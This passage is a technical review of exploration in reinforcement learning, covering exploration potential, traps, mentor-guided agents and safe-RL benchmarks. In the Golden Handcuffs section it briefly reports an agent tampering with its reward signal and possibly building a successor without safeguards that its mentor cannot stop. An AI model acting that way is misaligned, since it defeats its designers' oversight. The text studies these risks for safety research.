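Exploration potential = sum over environments ν of w(ν) × |V(ν) − V̂(ν)|

Here w(ν) is the probability the agent assigns to environment ν after its experience so far. V(ν) is the value that the best policy for ν would have if ν were the real environment, and V̂(ν) is the value that the agent's model currently predicts for the same policy. Leike scales values to lie between 0 and 1, so exploration potential does too. Exploration potential measures how much exploration is still needed, so it is low when the agent has explored a lot.

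For example, suppose a doctor knows that the standard treatment always scores 0.5 and thinks the new one is equally likely to average 0.75 or 0.25. The doctor's estimate for the new treatment is 0.5. If its true average is 0.75, it is the best treatment and the estimate is 0.25 too low. If its true average is 0.25, the standard treatment is best and the doctor already knows its value, so the error is 0. Exploration potential is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.125. One trial of the new treatment, with a result of 0 or 1, lowers it to about 0.094 either way. Giving the standard treatment to any number of patients leaves it at 0.125.

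Exploration potential depends on the prior. A sceptical doctor who has the same evidence but gives the new treatment only a 10% chance of averaging 0.75 starts with an exploration potential of 0.045. It also depends on the rewards. If the new treatment's average were equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.25, the standard treatment would be best in both cases and exploration potential would be zero, although the doctor would still lack one bit of information about the new treatment.

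Unlike regret, exploration potential does not depend on the true environment, so an agent can calculate it while still learning. Leike calculated it for several algorithms on a bandit with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. An agent that always pulled the best arm had zero regret, but its exploration potential hardly fell. Leike also tested an algorithm that always picks the arm expected to lower exploration potential most. After 10,000 rounds, its regret was lower than UCB's but not lower than Thompson sampling's. Leike warns that this strategy is generally poor at earning reward in MDPs.

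### What a low exploration potential guarantees

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment it considers possible, its expected loss compared with an optimal policy shrinks to zero. Leike proves that if the agent follows the policy that looks best to its model, then

Loss ≤ error in the predicted value of that policy + exploration potential / w(true environment)

The first term shrinks to zero if the agent sticks to such policies, because it learns to predict the results of its own actions. The second term covers actions the agent has not tried. If exploration potential is 0.01 and the agent gives the true environment a probability of 0.5, this term is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. An agent that brings exploration potential to zero and gradually stops exploring is therefore asymptotically optimal. It has to stop because an agent that pulls every arm in turn forever also reduces its exploration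 potential but keeps losing reward.

The converse holds only if each environment has one best policy and no very different policy comes arbitrarily close to it in value. Suppose the new treatment's average is either 0.5 or 0.25. A doctor who always gives the standard treatment is optimal in both cases. But if the formula uses the new treatment as the best policy when the two tie at 0.5, exploration potential stays at 0.0625 forever.

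### Whether the measure should ignore reward

Leike's argument for including reward uses three arms with average rewards of 0.6, 0.5 and −1 and equal noise. Pulling any arm is equally informative, so an agent that seeks information about the environment keeps pulling the third arm at a constant rate, even though a logarithmic number of pulls would be enough to rule it out.

The argument for ignoring reward is that the reward may change. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) points out that people often design reward functions by hand, which is difficult, so an agent may have to learn good policies for several of them in turn. If the designers later found that the third arm's reward had the wrong sign, the agent that had kept pulling that arm would have the better data.

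Preparing for any reward function takes many episodes, however. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an algorithm that explores an MDP without seeing any rewards and can then find a policy within ε of the best for any number of reward functions. The algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to S²A/ε², where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and no algorithm can do much better.

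Kandemir and Çelikok calculate how much regret increases when an adversary picks each reward function after seeing the agent's data. In some MDPs with S states, if the adversary also picks the starting states, even the best agent has about S^(1/4) times as much regret as it would with a fixed reward function. For agents that don't use earlier reward functions, the factor is √S. With 10,000 states, these factors are 10 and 100.

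An agent can also seek information that doesn't help it choose better actions. For example, an agent that groups similar states together may try to learn which observations each group produces. It then prefers a worse action that leads to many different observations, and its regret grows linearly as long as there are at least about twice as many states as episodes. So a measure that ignores reward still needs a rule for which information counts.

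### Comparing agents by the evidence they collect

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) propose a standard that covers everything an agent could have observed. They compare two policies by asking whether the history one collects could substitute for the history the other would have collected.

A world here is one way the environment might work. In each world, a policy's history, its list of actions and observations, has some probability distribution. A decoder is a rule, possibly with some randomness, that turns one policy's history into an imitation of another's. The rule can't depend on which world is real. Its error in a given world is the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitation and the original give to any event, so 0 means that the two distributions are the same and 1 means that they don't overlap.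 Each decoder is judged by its error in its worst world, and the error that counts is that of the decoder that does best by this standard.

Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if, for any fixed length of B's history, running A for long enough brings this error as close to zero as we like. If B does not also explore at least as well as A, then A explores strictly better.

The idea comes from the statistical work of David Blackwell and Lucien Le Cam. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) calls exact comparison "deliberately demanding" because it fails if A's evidence is less useful for even one decision problem. When someone chooses among options whose payoffs depend on the world and lie between 0 and 1, using the imitation instead of the real history lowers the best expected payoff by at most the error, whatever those payoffs are.

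### The alarm

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At the start, the agent chooses between two modes and can't switch later. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the machine's display then stays off. In play mode, the display stays on, and the agent can press buttons to make it show digits in random colours. The agent already knows how the display works. It can hear the alarm in both modes.

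Inspection is the better way to explore. To imitate an agent that chose play, the decoder generates random display output from the known rule and copies the alarm observations from the inspecting agent's history.

The reverse is impossible. Suppose a policy inspects with probability s, and consider its history after t steps. Now take two possible worlds, one where the alarm stays silent forever and one where it goes off at some point after step t. If the agent did not inspect, its history has the same distribution in both worlds, so the decoder must claim that the alarm will ring with the same probability q in both. It is then wrong with probability q in the silent world and 1 − q in the other. The agent fails to inspect with probability 1 − s, so

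Error in the silent world ≥ (1 − s) × q

Error in the late-alarm world ≥ (1 − s) × (1 − q)

These two lower bounds add up to 1 − s, so the larger is at least (1 − s)/2. A decoder that copies the answer when it has one and otherwise tosses a fair coin achieves exactly this error. A policy that inspects 60% of the time therefore has an error of 0.2, and one that never inspects has an error of 0.5. Waiting longer doesn't reduce the error because, although every alarm that is going to ring does so eventually, for any waiting time there is a possible world in which it rings later.

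### Intrinsic rewards that favour the display

Several well-known intrinsic rewards are highest for policies that never inspect:

- A count bonus pays more for observations that the agent has seen less often. Viteri and colleagues use 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier sightings. After inspection nearly every observation is the same, so the bonus over 1,000 steps is at most about 65. An agent that keeps the display busy can earn at least 85. For any run of 64 steps or more, every optimal policy skips inspection.
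- A reward for surprise pays for observations to which the agent gave a low probability. The display's colours are worth one bit each time, forever.
- Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it observes later. The buttons work only if the display is on, so the average reward is (1 − s)/2 bits per step. This is the same expression as the error, so the policies with the most empowerment are the ones with the largest error.

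Three other rewards fail, each in a different small MDP where one action reveals an unknown bit. If the reward is the entropy of the states visited, every optimal policy goes to a random state instead of revealing the bit, because this evens out its visits. A reward for varied actions and outcomes leads the agent to reveal the bit only a third of the time. DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning skills that an observer can tell apart, leads it to reveal the bit at most half the time.

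In the alarm example, all rewards for changes in belief favour inspection if the agent discounts later rewards, but some of them fail in other problems. Suppose the agent has to learn four random bits. One action reveals all four at once. Another reveals three of them, one at a time, and never the fourth. The table gives the total reward without discounting.

| Reward for each change in belief | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
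|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger (based on square roots of probabilities) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

Rewarding absolute changes gives the agent at most 2 for a single update, however much it learns, but 1 for each of the three bits learned separately. The agent therefore gets more reward by learning slowly, even though it learns less. Information gain avoids this because the gains from successive updates add up, on average, to the total reduction in uncertainty, however many updates it takes.

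### When a reward recognises every improvement

In the alarm example, information gain can't distinguish inspection from play if the agent doesn't discount. Viteri and colleagues give a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing and halve the probability of each successive delay, so the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, and every policy eventually gains both bits. After ten chances for the alarm to ring, a playing agent that has heard nothing assigns a probability of only about one in a thousand to a later alarm. Its average uncertainty disappears, but its error in the worst world stays at 0.5.

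The failure matters to anyone who wants a guarantee for every world, but someone who trusts the prior might reasonably care little about such unlikely ones.

When there are finitely many worlds and each has positive prior probability, the two views agree. If the least likely world has a probability of 1%, an average error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.1 in any world, so the worst error goes to zero whenever the average does. Viteri and colleagues prove that in this case, a policy that explores strictly better than another has higher total undiscounted information gain. The same is true of the Brier reward. For infinitely many worlds, they prove this only under further conditions, which the alarm example does not meet.

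They also construct a score that recognises every strict improvement for any set of worlds:

Score = 1 − sum over targets of (weight × error in reproducing that target)

The targets are an infinite list of histories that other policies could collect, chosen so that every possible finite history distribution is close to one on the list. The weights are positive and add up to 1.

### Policies that learn different things

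The choice of weights matters because one policy often explores better than another in some respects and worse in others. For example, an agent may be able to read only one of two unknown bits. If it reads the first with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second. A higher s reduces the first error but increases the second, so no value of s is better than another for both bits.

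Combining the two errors into a single score requires a judgement about which bit matters more. A designer who gives the first bit twice the weight of the second will prefer an agent that always reads the first. One who wants to minimize the larger error will choose s = 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 on each bit. The weights could reflect the tasks the designer expects the agent to face, but then the measure depends on reward again.

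Such conflicts were common when Viteri and colleagues calculated policies for 22 small sets of worlds. The agents acted for three steps and were tested on how well their histories could reproduce the hardest four-step target. Policies chosen to minimise average error on three-step targets did better than those chosen by the Brier reward in 18 cases and worse in two. But when they compared these policies with alternatives that earned at least as much Brier reward, neither policy's history could reproduce the other's in 21 of the 22 cases. They designed the comparison after looking at the cases, and in an earlier benchmark a similar score never beat the Brier reward, so it is unclear whether using the new score would lead to better policies in practice.

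### Limits on calculating the score

No algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy, even in a very simple environment. Suppose the environment has one unknown bit, which the agent can reveal at any time. For any computer program, we can define a policy that runs the program a little further at each step and reveals the bit only if the program halts. If the program halts, the agent ends up with the same evidence as one that revealed the bit immediately, so the two must have the same score. If the program never halts, the agent never reveals the bit and must have a lower score. An algorithm that could calculate the score to any desired accuracy could therefore determine whether any program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

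Calculation is possible when the agent acts for only a few steps, but the amount of computation grows quickly. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 128 deterministic plans for three steps, 32,768 for four and more than two billion for five. Researchers also need a list of possible worlds and the probability of every observation in each. They have these for a toy machine with an alarm, but would have to assume them for a robot in a real building.

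## Regret when mistakes cannot be undone

A robot in a real building can also fall down the stairs and never move again. Most regret guarantees don't cover accidents like this because they assume the agent can recover from any mistake.

### Resets and reachable states

Some researchers divide the run into episodes and reset the robot at the start of each. If 10,000 steps consist of 100 equal episodes, a robot that falls at the start of one loses at most 100 steps of reward, whereas it could lose 10,000 without resets. Others assume a communicating MDP, where the robot can always get back to where it was and the diameter limits how long this takes. A trap makes the diameter infinite, so a regret bound that grows with the diameter becomes useless.

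Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, objects that such guarantees either assume no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Neither is acceptable for surgery or a spacecraft, unless a simulation can reproduce everything that matters. Another workaround, listed by Plaut and colleagues, is to start the comparator in the agent's current state, so the robot locked in the bad room has zero regret.

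The reachability assumption is still common. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) relaxes it only slightly, by also allowing states that the agent eventually leaves for good under any policy. According to the paper, a key step in its argument may fail if the MDP has several regions the agent can't leave.

### One trap or a thousand small mistakes

Suppose an agent enters a trap at step s with probability p, and then loses c per step for the rest of the run. Its expected regret over T steps is at least

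p × c × (T − s)

If p, c and s are fixed, this grows in proportion to T, however well the agent does in its other runs. For a trap at the start that loses the agent 1 unit of reward per step, it is pT.

Suppose two agents each act for 10,000 steps. The reckless agent has a 1% chance of entering such a trap immediately and otherwise makes no mistakes. The clumsy agent makes 1,000 mistakes, each of which adds 0.1 to its regret, and recovers from all of them. Both agents have an expected regret of 100, which is 0.01 × 10,000 for the reckless agent and 1,000 × 0.1 for the clumsy one.

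| | Reckless agent | Clumsy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret over 10,000 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Regret in a typical run | 0 | 100 |
| Regret in the worst 1% of runs | 10,000 | 100 |
| Expected regret over 100,000 steps | 1,000 | 100 |

The last row assumes that the clumsy agent makes no more mistakes after step 10,000.

The two agents score the same, but the reckless agent's losses may never end. If engineers gave both agents an optimal policy at step 10,000, the clumsy agent would lose nothing more, but a reckless agent in the trap would go on losing 1 per step. KL-UCB also has very bad runs, but in those it eventually goes back to the better arm. Tests could also miss the danger, because there is a 37% chance that none of 100 runs of the reckless agent enters the trap, and the average regret would then be zero.

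To keep expected regret below √T, an agent has to keep its chance of entering such a trap early in the run below about 1/√T, which is 1% over 10,000 steps and 0.1% over a million. Small risks add up, so a thousand trials of unfamiliar actions, each with a 0.001% chance of ending in a trap, carry a total risk of about 1%.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner that predicts only the average result of an action can overlook a trap in the same way. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to reach a goal. A direct crossing takes 20 steps and a detour takes 24. In one environment the crossing is safe, and in another it leaves the robot stuck with probability 0.1. The paper shows that two environments like these can have the same average predictions, so the planner behaves the same way in both. If it takes the detour, it wastes 4 steps in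 the safe environment. If it crosses, it uses an average of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 steps in the dangerous one, which is 4 more than the detour.

### Why the agent can't safely find out

Kosoy defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow at least linearly once the agent reaches it, and gives an example. In the starting state, action a brings a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. Action b leads to a state where every reward from then on is 0. A second environment swaps a and b. An agent that takes b first with probability q has an expected regret of at least about qT in the original environment and (1 − q)T in the swapped one. One of these must be at least T/2, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in both.

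In a bandit, an agent with low regret on every problem has to try each arm and learn from the worse ones. Here, the agent would have to enter the trap to discover it.

Avoiding the trial can lead to just as much regret. Suppose there is also an action c, which always gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent in the same state. An agent that always takes c is safe but has a regret of T/2 in both environments. If the environments are equally likely, an agent that guesses between a and b also has an expected regret of about T/2, although it has a 50% chance of entering the trap.

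An agent can also miss the best policy because it has sensibly stopped exploring. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe a Bayesian agent, which maximises expected reward under its prior. The agent has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent's prior includes a 50% chance that the switch never happens. The discount factor is 0.9.

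At the start, the uncertain action has a 25% chance of already paying 1. The value of trying it once is therefore at least 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.59, which is better than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay is then 1 in 103. The value of another try is at most 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the action would have started paying at step 200, the agent loses 0.5 per step from then on.

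Whether caution lowers regret depends on the world the agent is in. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested this on a two-armed bandit where one arm could be a trap. Bayesian agents that expected a mostly safe world kept pulling the trapped arm when that expectation was wrong. But when the world was mostly safe, they had substantially lower regret than an agent designed to prepare for the worst case.

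### What happens to agents that try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove a much more general result about the danger of exploring. It covers all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no resets. The agent only has to be asymptotically optimal, which here means that it eventually does as well as possible from the position it has reached, even if that position is a trap. This requirement is much weaker than sublinear regret against a policy that starts from the beginning.

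The theorem also requires that, in the real environment, the agent never approaches a position where it can expect nearly the maximum reward forever. This condition is called the No Heaven Assumption.

Under this assumption, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must carry out every computable plan of finite length infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

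To see why, suppose the agent stopped after ten attempts. Some other environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh attempt, and then pays the maximum reward forever. The agent would see the same things in both environments, so it would stop after ten attempts in both and fall short of the optimal policy forever in the other environment.

Suppose one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried. The agent's chance of surviving a thousand attempts is at most 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. Under the theorem, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if there is no recognisable, recurring situation in which the agent could bring it about with at least some fixed probability. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues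 describe the agent as either destroyed or incapacitated.

"Incapacitated" is a strong word for an agent that cannot destroy itself, but Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach that point. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program. An agent could also be unable to destroy itself because someone had made its surroundings safe. Similarly, they say, parents try to arrange things so that a child may break an arm but not a neck.

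The theorem gives no timescale, and it covers only agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. A robot that already knew there was no great reward at the bottom of the stairs would not have to fall down them to find out. Another version covers agents whose average loss shrinks to zero, but under that version opportunities for destruction may continue at an ever smaller share of steps.

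Their response is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee may let the mentor choose the action, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward according to its own beliefs. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The mentor doesn't have to be close to optimal, but Mentee's initial beliefs must give some probability to the mentor's actual policy.

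In experiments, Mentee moved around 10-by-10 grids where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that subtracted 30 from its reward on every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also earned more than its mentor, and deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. But Mentee is not safe in general. It leaves risky exploration to the mentor, but it can still enter a trap while trying to earn reward if its beliefs are wrong.

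### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy proves a regret bound for an agent that can delegate. In each round, the agent either acts itself or lets an advisor act and observes the advisor's action and its result. In the example with the two swapped actions, the agent needs to delegate only once, because the advisor takes the safe action and the agent can repeat it for the rest of the run.

The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least a small fixed probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. An advisor can meet both conditions and still be a poor guide. In an ordinary bandit, where no action leads to a trap, an advisor that picked arms at random would qualify, but an agent that always delegated to it would have linear regret.

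Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and the advisor. It samples one according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, as in Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take the same action in that state according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent also removes hypotheses that have become very unlikely. This risks discarding the true one, but remote possibilities might otherwise force the agent to keep delegating.

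If the discount factor makes rewards matter for about T steps, regret is of order T^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that means a regret of 1,000 and 10 delegations when T is 10,000, and a regret of a million and 100 delegations when T is 100 million. Both also grow roughly like N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, which is a factor of about 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions.

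### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, so the agent may never return to one it has asked the mentor about. It never sees rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers about what to do in the current state.

The agent can reuse an answer only by applying it to similar states. Plaut and colleagues assume that the resulting error is at most a constant times the distance between the original state and the new one. They show that without such an assumption, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the mentor's policy is easy to learn. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

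The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts what the mentor would do. It then looks through the earlier states where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar, and finds the nearest one where the mentor took the predicted action. If that state is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it follows the prediction. It also sometimes asks at random to improve its predictions. The distance limit is smaller for longer runs.

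An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), addresses only the safety part of the problem. It treats the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. With a risk of one in 10,000 per round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds is 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires a risk of about one in a million per round.

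Sublinear regret is therefore too weak a goal when the payoffs are probabilities of survival, because it only makes the average extra risk per round go to zero. The total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, has to go to zero as the planned run gets longer. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues show how this gives low regret in an MDP. If the total extra risk is at most R, then

Regret ≤ (T + 1) × R

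If an agent does no worse than its mentor except with probability R, its expected regret relative to the mentor is at most RT, a bound closely related to the formula pT, because the agent can lose at most 1 per step for T steps. This regret is sublinear as long as R shrinks toward zero as the planned run gets longer.

An agent that does nothing might avoid every catastrophe and still earn no reward, so avoiding catastrophe in one particular MDP isn't enough to ensure high reward. The result holds because the agent's safety guarantee must cover every definition of catastrophe that satisfies the assumption about similar states. Under one such definition, ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached is a catastrophe, so the agent has to stay close to what the mentor would have done. Kosoy's agent, by contrast, can approach optimal reward even with a poor advisor.

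The bounds are weak when describing a state takes many numbers. With n numbers, both regret and the number of questions grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, ignoring constants, this is about 32,000 if n is 1 and 530,000 if n is 10. A regret of 530,000 could mean a 53% chance of entering a trap at the start and losing 1 per step. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large. They also note that the agent has to measure distances between states perfectly, which is like always knowing when a situation is unfamiliar, and researchers can't yet build a detector that does this reliably.

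### A pessimistic agent with two guarantees

Low regret against a mentor doesn't always mean an agent is safe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a regret bound and a separate safety result for the same agent. The agent has a prior over every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones, and normally takes the action with the highest expected reward.

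Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If L is 999, even a 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever lowers the expected value to at most 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value is −1 or lower. Mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from them.

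The agent's regret compared with the best mentor is at most of order T^(2/3), up to smaller factors. The number of steps at which its expected future reward falls short of the best mentor's by more than a given amount grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The share of steps that mentors control shrinks to zero, but this can take a very long time. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's schedule gives mentors control of about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

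This bound can't guarantee safety because it compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap can still have no regret.

Ebtekar and Cohen also want protection against harm that the reward function leaves out. An agent that maximises reward may get it in a way its designers never intended, such as by tampering with the reward signal. Reward obtained this way still lowers regret, regardless of the comparator.

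The safety result therefore concerns events rather than reward. If L is large enough, the agent's own choices never cause an event before a mentor's do, provided a computer program can recognise the event from the record of what has happened so far. So if the mentors never cause a particular kind of catastrophe, the agent won't either. This is because the prior includes worlds in which the first occurrence of the event makes every later reward −L. These worlds have more weight when the event is simpler to describe, and they lead the agent to expect a disaster and hand over control.

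This wouldn't be enough on its own, because an agent that always obeyed its mentors would satisfy it without ever learning to act alone. Strengthening one guarantee also weakens the other. Each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises an event doubles the L needed to prevent it, and part of the regret bound grows like L². Preventing events that take ten more bits to describe therefore requires an L about 1,000 times larger, which makes that part of the bound about a million times larger.

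The agent also can't be computed exactly, so any real version would be an approximation. Because it can't tell good novelty from bad, it may never achieve anything its mentors couldn't achieve first. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without the same safeguards, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

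## The case for measuring exploration directly where safety matters

Ebtekar and Cohen had to prove their safety result separately because it did not follow from their regret bound. Similarly, people who test agents can report regret alone, or they can also record what the agent tried and what harm it did. The arguments for the fuller record concern harms missing from the reward, harms that fall on particular people, and exploration that continues after deployment.

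### Harms missing from the reward

Regret doesn't count harm that the reward leaves out, but engineers who discover the harm later can still calculate it from a record of the agent's actions. If each pull of D in the five-arm example did 5 units of hidden damage, they could infer from a regret of 20 only that the total was at most 250 units. With the visit counts, they could calculate that the B agent did no damage, the D agent did 250 units and the mixed agent did 100.

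If designers already know about a harm, they can score it separately. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), an early attempt to standardise this, is a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding dangerous areas and fragile objects. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei that introduced it, proposed that every task have a reward for doing the job and a separate cost, usually 1 for each step on which the robot does something unsafe. The designer then sets a limit on the expected cost per episode.

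The alternative is to subtract a penalty for unsafe steps from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that designers can't work out the right penalty in advance from the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that produces a safe final policy doesn't keep the agent safe while it is learning.

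At the time, researchers had no agreed way to measure safety during learning. Some compared learning curves by eye, and others counted how often an agent entered an unsafe state. Ray and colleagues recommended the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It includes costs below the limit because equal total costs usually mean equal risk. If the limit is 25 per 1,000-step episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit.

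Their results show that a final score can leave out much of the cost incurred during training. They tested PPO, which ignored costs, and PPO-Lagrangian, which raises the penalty when costs exceed the limit and lowers it when they fall below. Averaged over 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian's final policy exceeded the limit by only about 3% of the amount that PPO's did, but its cost rate over all of training was about 25% of PPO's. Its return was only 24% of PPO's.

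Critics of this approach argue that designers who write bad reward functions will write bad cost functions too. Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn cost functions from human feedback, just as they can learn reward functions. They also expect a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" to carry over from one task to another more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. This is a good reason to keep known harms separate from the reward, but engineers still need the record of actions for harms nobody has thought of.

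### Violations that cancel out

Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose costs swing widely can have the same cost rate as a run with constant costs, even though the swings are clearly worse.

An MDP with limits on expected costs is called a constrained MDP. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways to add up violations. If C(k) is the expected cost of the policy used in episode k, and d is the limit, then

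Signed violation = sum over episodes of [C(k) − d]

Sum of excesses = sum over episodes of max(0, C(k) − d)

The table compares three agents over 100 episodes with a limit of 1 per episode.

| Cost per episode | Total cost | Signed violation | Sum of excesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every time | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternately 0 and 2 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 0 every time | 0 | −100 | 0 |

The alternating agent breaks the limit in half of its episodes, but in the signed violation the other half offset the excess. The sum of excesses avoids this cancellation. However, it is zero both for an agent that always uses its full allowance and for one that does no harm, so the total cost is also worth reporting.

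A common learning method can produce this alternation. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route with a reward of 9 and a cost of 2, and a slow route with a reward of 5 and a cost of 0. The method subtracts a penalty for each unit of cost and picks the route with the higher remaining reward. If the penalty is 1.9, the fast route is worth 9 − 3.8 = 5.2, so the robot takes it and exceeds the limit. The method then raises the penalty to 2.1, which reduces the fast route's value to 4.8. The robot takes the slow route, and the method lowers the penalty back to 1.9.

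The best policy within the limit tosses a coin to choose the route, for an average reward of 7 and an average cost of 1. Compared with that policy, the alternating robot gains 2 on each fast trip and loses 2 on each slow one, so its regret is also zero. If it always took the fast route, its regret would be negative.

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) found such swings in simulations of a small constrained MDP. A standard algorithm that adjusts the penalty for breaking the limit kept breaking it however long it ran. Their version damps the swings by rewarding randomness in the policy and discouraging high penalties. The standard algorithm scored better on the signed measures but worse on the sums of excesses, so which algorithm looked safer depended on the measure. They had designed the problem so that reward and safety conflicted, because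 otherwise the swings may not appear.

Efroni and colleagues left open whether methods that adjust the penalty for exceeding the limit could keep the sum of excesses sublinear. Müller and colleagues proved that their version can, with a bound of order K^0.93 over K episodes. Ignoring constants, that is about 380,000 over a million episodes, so the guarantee is weak. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, made the bound almost constant by having the agent aim well below the limit at first and relax this margin as it learns. The tradeoff is a weaker bound on lost reward, of order K^(5/6), or about 100,000 over a million episodes, whereas some other methods achieve √K, or 1,000.

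Without further assumptions, no agent can meet the limit in every episode of an unknown constrained MDP. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent can't know an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

All these bounds concern expected costs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on expected cost doesn't guarantee that each run stays within it. The coin-tossing robot's excesses sum to zero, yet half of its deliveries have a cost of 2, as do half of the alternating robot's. A policy with a 1% chance of a cost of 100 also meets the limit of 1. *SHAPO* (2026) therefore aims to avoid rare, very high costs as well as to keep total training cost low.

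### What a current benchmark measures

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safe-learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. It trains each method for 500 million steps, usually with ten runs, and the main tables report scores only for the final policy.

The results support keeping costs separate from the reward. A method that subtracted costs from the reward ended within the cost limit on 50% of the tasks, counting each level separately, while PPO-Lagrangian did so on 96%. A different penalty might have worked better, but Ray and colleagues had warned that choosing one is difficult. PPO-Lagrangian was also cautious, earning the highest reward of any safe policy on only two of the 24 tasks, compared with eight for another method, P3O.

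An appendix reports safety during training for four of the methods on the easiest level, measured as the average excess cost over the training period divided by the cost limit. P3O learned fastest on average, but it also had the largest excess on every task except one. When a simulated human had to walk forward without exceeding a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the cost limit. Three of the four methods broke the cost limit while training on this task, although all four met it at the end. The exception, FOCOPS, barely learned the task, so staying within the limit doesn't show that it explored safely.

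Tomilin and colleagues count only costs above the limit and calculate them from evaluations of the policy. Ray and colleagues wanted to count everything the agent did in training, because the policy that collects data can be more dangerous than the one researchers evaluate. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports costs during data collection and evaluation separately. On at least one task, some methods had higher costs during data collection because nothing restrained their optimistic exploration.

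Confirming a small difference between methods takes many runs. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% margin of error on a final score was about 40% of the average with three runs per task, the number Ray and colleagues used, and 22% with five.

### Harms that fall on particular people

Regret adds up losses without recording who bears them, so a loss of 10 to one patient counts the same as a loss of 0.1 to each of 100 patients. Zuo and colleagues give the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe errors may cause irreversible harm that later good results can't make up for.

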